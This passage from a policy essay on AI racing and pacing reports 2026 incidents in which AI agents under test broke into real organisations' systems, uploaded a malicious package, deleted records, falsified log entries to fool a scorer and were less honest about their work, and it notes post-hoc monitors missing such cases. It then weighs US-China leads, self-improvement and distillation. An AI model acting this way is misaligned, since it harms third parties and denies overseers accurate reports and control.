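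In between, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and a leak of ChatGPT users' private images. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in the latest American cases the agents gathered only public information, but reposted some of it elsewhere without being instructed to.

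### Real targets in simulated exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three it found in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

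The same outside company had built all four exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public store most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one of the same name, downloaded the real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded that the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

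At first Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. A company that had accepted the first explanation would have closed the internet connection and left the model unchanged.

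Anthropic strengthened its monitoring, set conditions for outside testers and invited METR to investigate. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. That is progress, but the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but the monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as simulated.

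Meta and Google had similar incidents. In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a set-up mistake (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number at three.

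These cases do badly on speed, one of the conditions for learning. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. By the time Anthropic found it, at least two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had attacked real systems in similar exercises. In the inequality above, *d* alone was longer than *T*.

Public knowledge of these incidents depended on the companies' willingness to disclose them. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail about its case. The Decoder reports that METR, which has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, wants developers to keep systematic records and submit the most serious incidents to deeper investigation. Anthropic also used Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts its first scan had flagged, because there were too many for a human team. People may never learn of misbehaviour that a reviewing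 model misses.

Most of the damage was limited, but some was hard to reverse. A company can replace stolen credentials and restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't make leaked images private again.

All these break-ins happened during training or testing, so they don't show that releasing a model to the public is the best way to find its faults. An accelerationist can point out that the version customers use may be safer. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often. That supports deploying models with their safeguards on, but it also means that a company can create danger by developing a model it never intends to release.

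### How much comfort to take from the damage

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the break-ins were failures of containment, and that the security practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees, since it thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. On this reading, 2026 went roughly as advocates of gradual release would hope. Models did limited damage, companies found the weak points, and the next models behaved better.

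Better containment would not have helped in one case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Containment is also a poor long-term answer because companies want to sell agents that can use the internet.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes on Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls the attack a warning shot, and says its models are approaching a level at which people could really lose control of them.

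Later warnings may be harder to see, partly because the agents were already working on ways to falsify their own records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. Where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. But the same methods could deceive a person, and a more capable system might use them well enough that nobody opens an investigation.

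The two readings differ mainly over what kept the damage small. In July it was largely that the agents used their extensive access to another company's servers to look for clues about a test. If they had pursued money or control over a power grid with the same persistence, the results would have been much worse. But some agents left after writing that the attack was unethical, and one tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the incidents are reasonable evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they have found it, but weak evidence that they will find the next one in time.

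### Huang's rule for unsafe products

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, treats the problem as one of product safety. In September 2026 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies should not ship a product before it is ready, and that if labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He supports outside safety audits. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the labs' balance to reverse.

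A few days earlier Huang had told CBS News that the industry should go as fast as it can, whatever anyone else does, and that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. In August he had advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees the later statement as the opposite of the earlier one. The two statements are compatible if "as fast as it can" means as fast as a company can go while keeping control. But that reading limits how fast companies should go, and it would have required OpenAI to stop in September 2026, as OpenAI did.

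Huang's rule is sensible for chips, because a faulty processor does no harm until somebody ships it, and the manufacturer can compensate customers who lose money. But most of the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were still in testing, so the decision whether to ship them came too late to prevent the break-ins. His demand for containment covers the testing stage, but the companies had wrongly believed their experiments were contained. He also relies on civil and possibly criminal liability to keep companies careful, but no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

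OpenAI applied the rule to a product on 28 September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal), GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI found these faults in internal tests, before any customer had used the model.

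### Whether steadier is faster

Accelerationists usually treat safety work as lost time, but the writer Venkatesh Rao takes the opposite view in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026). Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular in the American military, which means that people who hurry make mistakes and then lose more time fixing them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same point with the example of long-distance runners. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might be as fast as a sprint or faster.

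Whether a steady pace would get a company further than a fast one with stoppages depends on how much slower the steady pace has to be. Over half a year, a company that loses two weeks to stoppages gets as far as one that never stops and runs at 92% of full speed. If it loses eight weeks, the equivalent is 69%. Rao's argument therefore works if moderate precautions would prevent long stoppages, but not if the precautions would slow a company by half.

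OpenAI's first pause, after the Hugging Face attack, stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. On a fixed computing budget, that leaves about 17% less work, or a little over four weeks' worth in half a year. Monitoring everything from January would therefore have set OpenAI back by more than two weeks of training by July, but probably by less than both pauses and the abandoned release together. This comparison is rough, because monitoring applies to only part of OpenAI's work, and no monitoring system prevents every incident.

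The release dates are less favourable to Rao. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). That was less than seven weeks after it discovered the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November, only about a month after OpenAI had planned to launch the model it cancelled. The company appeared to move fast, suffer two setbacks and still stay near the front of the field. Nobody can observe how far OpenAI would have got at a steadier pace, so the record doesn't prove that steadier development is faster.

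It does give accelerationists less reason to fear stopping, though. If two pauses and a cancelled model delayed OpenAI's customers by only a month or two, careful developers can stop when something goes wrong without losing much time. Other companies seem to have reached a similar view. In mid-August Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September it had also paused some of its training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since joined calls for pacing across the industry.

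OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Each pause delays its work, but other people bear much of the burden of the failures that cause it. Parrack notes that by late October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, and each of them had to find out what the agents had done. A company that considers only its own release dates when comparing sprinting with a steady pace ignores that burden, and will go faster than it would if it had to bear the burden itself.

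## Why being first is said to matter

How much a delay of a month or two, like OpenAI's, harms the United States depends on what a country gains by being ahead (premise 4). Accelerationists describe four ways a lead in AI could become lasting power. AI could speed up its own development, so the leader pulls further ahead. The leader's economy could grow faster than its rivals' for years. Its armed forces could become too strong to resist. Finally, other countries could build their economies on the leader's technology and find it hard to switch.

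In its strongest form, the premise is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on everyone else. Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the case for racing towards such an advantage contains four claims: that AI could provide it in principle, that the United States could get it soon, that an American advantage would be good, and that trying for it would still be the best policy after China had reacted. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted.

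These ideas shaped policy before Donald Trump returned to office. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden came to believe that human-level AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. They tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips.

### What a six-month lead is worth

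METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, counted in the time a person would need. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that this length was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. At that pace, a country with a six-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can (2^(6/4)). When the leader's model can finish a job that takes a person eight hours, the follower's can finish one that takes just under three.

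Six months later, the leader's model can do a 23-hour job and the follower's can do an eight-hour one. The difference in hours has tripled, but the ratio is still 2.8 and the follower is still six months behind. The ratio grows only if the leader starts to improve faster than the follower.

Suppose the leader speeds up first and the follower makes the same change when it reaches the same stage. Once both have settled into the new pace, a lead of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d), where *d* is the new doubling time in months.

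| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Four months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Two months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| One month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If AI capability doubles every four months, a country six months behind has a weaker version of the same tool, and the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.8. If capability doubles every month, the follower may have nothing that can compete. If the follower never speeds up, the gap grows without limit. For example, when the leader doubles every two months and the follower every four, the factor rises from 2.8 to about 23 within a year. But if both move to a two-month doubling time on the same day, perhaps because someone publishes a discovery that both can use, the factor stays at 2.8 and the six-month lead shrinks to three months.

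A leader can also speed up by buying more chips, but only as fast as companies can build data centres and power stations. AI that does AI research could raise the pace much more quickly. The case for a finish line therefore rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

Task length is only a rough guide to a country's power, however. A country whose models can complete coding tasks 2.8 times as long doesn't have 2.8 times the industrial or military strength. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that puts the doubling time closer to three and a half months, cautions that METR tests only coding, which AI companies work on more than anything else.

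### AI that speeds up AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a decisive advantage in his June 2024 monograph, *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build AI that could do an AI researcher's job within a few years. They could then run millions of copies day and night, and might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. If all progress sped up tenfold, a doubling time of four months would fall to 12 days. A country that reached this pace six months before its rival would be ahead by a factor of more than 30,000 when the rival began to accelerate.

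For this to happen, AI must take over nearly all of the research, because the work that people still do soon limits the overall speed. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work instantaneous and people do the rest one step after another at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 1.35 times when AI does 26% of the work, 2 times at 50% and 10 times at 90%.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time. Anthropic published these figures itself, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its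 own models rated how much of each task Claude had led, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the steep rise.

Outside researchers have found a speed-up too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

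The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much it supports the conclusion. Still, the result surprised people who had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

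If task length followed the same pattern, doubling the pace would cut the doubling time from four months to two. A six-month lead would then amount to a factor of 8 by the time the follower had also sped up, which is much more than 2.8 but far less than 30,000. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires each improvement in AI to produce a further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

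The main uncertainty is whether it will compound. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of their own. Yet agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says that compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

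Agents have improved since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March. But their success rate ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The evidence from 2026 makes self-improvement a serious possibility within a few years, but gives much less support to the idea that self-improving AI will suddenly outpace human researchers.

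### How long a discovery stays secret

Even a real acceleration gives no lasting lead if rivals copy it quickly. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, argue that rivals usually do. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

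If rivals could reproduce every discovery after four months, ideas alone would make the leader's AI at most twice as capable as theirs when capability doubles every four months, and four times as capable when it doubles every two. Law professors Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement would bring exponential gains. If it doesn't, they expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

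Accelerationists have two good replies. The first is that copying an idea doesn't supply the chips to run it. The Decoder reports that in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, only compute limits the pace of progress. According to Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. A Chinese company that learned how to automate research would therefore have far fewer automated researchers than its American rivals. The second reply is that leads can last where they depend on industrial capacity and know-how, as they have for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson concede this, but they think AI is different because researchers change jobs and anyone can query a released model.

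The leader can also keep its best models to itself. Rivals can't distil a model they have no access to, and they may not know that a new method works. But this defence conflicts with accelerationism's first premise, because hospitals and factories can't use a model that stays in the laboratory. Holding models back to extend a country's lead also delays the productivity gains from using them.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that the assumption needed to justify an AI race is also a strong reason for caution. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that Edison, Ford and Gates got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but every developed country ended up with the technology and the balance of power hardly changed. A country that is a little behind in such a technology has a slightly worse version of it. AI would be a race only if it improved itself so fast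 that a six-month lead could become decisive overnight. But in that case nobody would have time to correct a faulty system before it became vastly more powerful, so anyone who expects this should worry about alignment first.

The argument works against anyone who dismisses alignment by saying AI is ordinary and then demands speed by saying AI will decide the fate of the world. It doesn't cover the intermediate case, which the measurements of 2026 make more plausible. If research goes two or three times as fast for several years, a lead becomes worth much more than it was for cars, and developers still have weeks or months to test each model. Being ahead and being careful would then both matter, and developers would have to divide the available time between them.

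### Growth that compounds

Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch argue that being ahead matters even in a race without a finish line. They wrote *AI Race* for the newsletter ChinaTalk after thousands of people called for a six-month pause in 2023. The article distinguishes definite races, such as a marathon, where only the order at the end counts, from indefinite ones, where a competitor can win back any loss but is in danger whenever it is behind. Their example of an indefinite race is the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. If Britain built one more, Germany could build two, and neither ever secured an irreversible lead.

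Advocates of rapid deployment argue that AI is a race with no fixed end, in which even a short lag could have long consequences. If China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap between its GDP and that of the United States could widen exponentially. This would matter in a long war, which they argue is decided by economic size. They cite the historian Mark Harrison, who found that the Allies overcame better-prepared armies in the Second World War because they could produce more and replace their losses. They add that AI could move from civilian to military production even more easily than the American car factories that made tanks and aircraft during that war.

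Compounding takes time, though. Suppose AI raised growth in the leading country to 10% a year while its rival continued at 4%. After six months, the leader's economy would have gained less than 3% on the rival's, and after five years, 32%. A short head start at the frontier therefore matters little to growth unless something keeps the follower from adopting the same technology for years. The follower might lack the chips for enough compute, or it might face institutional resistance or a lack of trained workers, which have little to do with who trained the best model.

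### Military superiority

Aschenbrenner's military argument starts from the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons a few decades more advanced than Iraq's destroyed a large army and lost very few soldiers. He believes superintelligence could fit decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of only a year or two might be just as decisive. He suggests such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to locate an enemy's submarines. He also wants a comfortable lead for safety, because being one or two years ahead would let a country slow down at a dangerous moment, which it might not dare to do if it were only two months ahead.

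Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a gentler strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, secure its supply chain and limit its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would seek "robust military superiority", as Mateusz quotes the essay, and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even its rivals would eventually prefer this deal to a contest they couldn't win. The coalition wouldn't need total domination, but it would need a large enough lead to negotiate from strength, and it would have to keep that lead while other governments decided. The pacing he now supports is compatible with this plan only if the coalition can slow down without losing its lead.

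To turn a large technical lead into a decisive military advantage, a country has to turn its software into working weapons, be able to survive or prevent nuclear retaliation, and act before its rival catches up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear forces, because many of them are not connected to networks that an attacker could enter. They also question what winning would mean, since a lead would last only if the winner conquered its rival, destroyed its ability to do AI research or threatened it with annihilation. Few politicians who talk about winning the race say they want to do any of these things.

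The atomic bomb is the best historical test of whether being first matters, because the United States had it and its rivals did not. Alexander says nobody can have a slightly worse nuclear bomb that destroys half a city. He thinks AI will be more like the stealth bomber, where the rival has a somewhat inferior aircraft. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that even the nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and built a bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and was unwilling to start another war. An accelerationist can reply that superintelligence might disarm an enemy without killing millions, which would make a government more willing to use its advantage. No one has demonstrated anything close to such a capability.

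Mateusz adds that countries often fail to get their way even against much weaker countries. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to achieve its political aims, and China is far stronger than any of those opponents.

A more practical reason to want an advantage is that even a smaller one can prevent a war. Prasad and Welch worry that if China temporarily drew level with the United States and expected to fall behind again, its leader, Xi Jinping, might attack Taiwan while he had the chance. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from the historian Nick Mulder. But their examples also count against their argument, because in both the danger came from a country that saw its position getting worse. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because Japanese leaders expected their country to become more dependent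 on it, and some Chinese Nationalists preferred to fight Japan in 1937 because they expected Japan to grow stronger every year. An American lead that kept growing would put China in the same position, and might tempt it to sabotage American laboratories or worse. This argument therefore favours a steady lead over one that visibly accelerates.

### Markets and standards

In its July 2025 plan, the White House predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These advantages will last only if customers find it hard to switch providers. Social network users, for example, find it hard to leave because their friends are there. Arbel and Tokson see little such difficulty in AI, where many customers treat models as interchangeable and choose by price or convenience, and companies change places at the top of the rankings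 every month. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that companies may yet find ways to keep their customers.

Customers are more likely to be locked in by the infrastructure and working practices around a model than by the model itself. A programmer can easily redirect requests to another company, but it is harder to switch for a government with a long data-centre contract or a firm whose agents have learned its procedures over several years. If this lock-in is the source of power over other countries, an exporter needs reliable hardware, low prices and patient sales staff more than a six-month lead in model quality, which hardly matters to a customer such as a tax office that would be content with last year's model.

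In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Mitre counted at least five separate races. Half a year later, in *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl described simultaneous contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, the technology other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and armed forces. An edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in the others. He thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines. He fears that the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China makes this more likely.

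Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence merges these contests into one, since a country with millions of automated scientists could soon design better robots, chips and factories too. That is possible, but the country would still have to build what they design, and China already has more factories. His argument also depends entirely on AI improving itself. Without that, Kahl's description fits the evidence better.

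The rivalry can still be real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and the other between superpowers. Governments and firms can behave as if they were in a race even when no final victory is possible. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race encourages each side to treat the other's investments as a threat.

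### Invention and use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied how earlier technologies changed the balance of power. He concludes, most fully in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, through their whole economies. He argues that this matters more than inventing the technology or dominating the most prominent new industry.

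In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted across many industries, and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. A century later, Japan captured much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. One reason it didn't, according to Ding, is that American businesses used computers more widely.

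Hulten's theorem gives a similar result on a small scale. It estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of work affected by the cost saving on that work. A country that uses the best models on 5% of its work and cuts costs there by 43% raises productivity by about 2.2%, while one that uses weaker models on 15% of its work and cuts costs there by 21% gains about 3.2%.

ChinaTalk's editors point readers to Ding's work as evidence that economic growth matters for national power, and he does support that part of the argument for competing. But his history gives little support to Prasad and Welch's conclusion that the United States must develop the technology first. Even OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to stress invention, wrote in January 2026 that the biggest gains from past general-purpose technologies came from turning new capabilities into everyday use.

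Ding's argument faces two serious objections. The first is that it rests on only a few cases, none of which involved a technology that could improve itself. The second is that earlier technologies took decades to spread, which gave latecomers time to catch up, whereas a new AI model can reach a billion phones in a day. This second objection applies mainly to chatbots and software, because hospitals, factories and armies are slow to adopt even a finished model.

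Ding's finding is perhaps the best historical argument for rapid deployment, because the country that uses AI most widely should gain the most power from it. For the same reason, it weakens the case for racing to build the most advanced models. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage" and would have the United States build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and help companies and workers to use AI. All of that could go ahead at full speed even if, for a year, OpenAI and Anthropic took twice as long to test each new model.

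## How far ahead the United States is, and what China is aiming for

The best public American models are several months ahead of China's in capability, and the United States has about nine times as much compute. Which country leads in using AI depends on the measure. American companies invest far more in AI, while China has many more factory robots and more electricity. These leads could disappear in different ways, so a policy that protects one may do nothing for another.

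### Months behind on models

News reports in 2026 disagreed about whether the gap between the two countries' models was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which followed a US government test in May, reported that it was widening. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that it was shrinking. By late November, Chinese models might be falling up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Part of the disagreement comes from timing, because the lag grows every day until a Chinese company releases a strong model, and then it drops at once.

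The lag also depends on which models are compared. A Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an American one, so the lag looks too long when counted from the last American model it beats and too short when counted from the next one above it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

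Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American models held every record on the index. The best Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the lag at about eight months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

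p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, but its lead must be less than five percentage points on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time.

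An eight-month lag is therefore compatible with reports that the two countries are almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These percentages mean little without knowing which test was used. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics competition. But GPT-5.5 scored 78% to DeepSeek's 44% at rewriting programs in another programming language, and 79% to 46% on a set of abstract puzzles.

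DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included some that are not public. But CAISI answers to a political appointee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who responded to an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek by declaring that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

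The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones specifically at hacking. In July, it put that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was roughly unchanged. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a similar gap for hacking and a longer one for overall ability.

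| Tester | Chinese models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Best at each date since 2023 | General ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4 months |

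The last three rows count from the release of the American model that the Chinese one matched to the release of the Chinese one.

A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability when the leader speeds up. Epoch AI found that in the first part of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It also found that the best models had been gaining only 14 points a year since late 2024, a pace at which 8 points takes seven months. The lag was as short as four months because the leaders had sped up. The record on the index was 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 a year later, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

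Most of these tests cover only released models. American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves or a few partners for months, so the gap between the best models in existence is probably larger than the table shows. But nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what they are holding back.

### Copying a model and stealing one

Some of China's progress comes from distilling American models, which means sending a model a huge number of prompts and training another model on its answers. The original developer arrived at those answers through expensive trial and error, but the developer copying them pays little more than the price of using the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms also help supply Chinese developers'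 training data.

A developer that copies another company's model can learn only what appears in that model's outputs. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between step 28 and step 29. On 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into an attack, K3 never gained full control of the target. The best American models did so on about 20.

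The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains this uneven performance. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so answers copied from Claude would contain very little of it. This is plausible, but less so now that Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, released in October, has matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new hacking exercises. Either Moonshot found a way around the blocks or it taught its model these skills itself.

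tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself, with its own chips, researchers and data, and what it gets from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks and espionage. If it is large, the lag of several months understates how far behind China would be on its own. It would also weaken the premise that China's pace does not depend on America's. No published estimate separates the two parts, so nobody can yet say by how much.

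Stealing a model's weights would close the gap faster than distillation. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the whole model, including abilities its developer never made public. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state could take most of it overnight, and notes that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government.

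Neither method gives the copier any chips. After a successful theft, China would have the same model as the United States but about a ninth as much computing power to run it and train the next one. It would therefore begin to fall behind again unless it stole the next model too.

### Nine to one in compute

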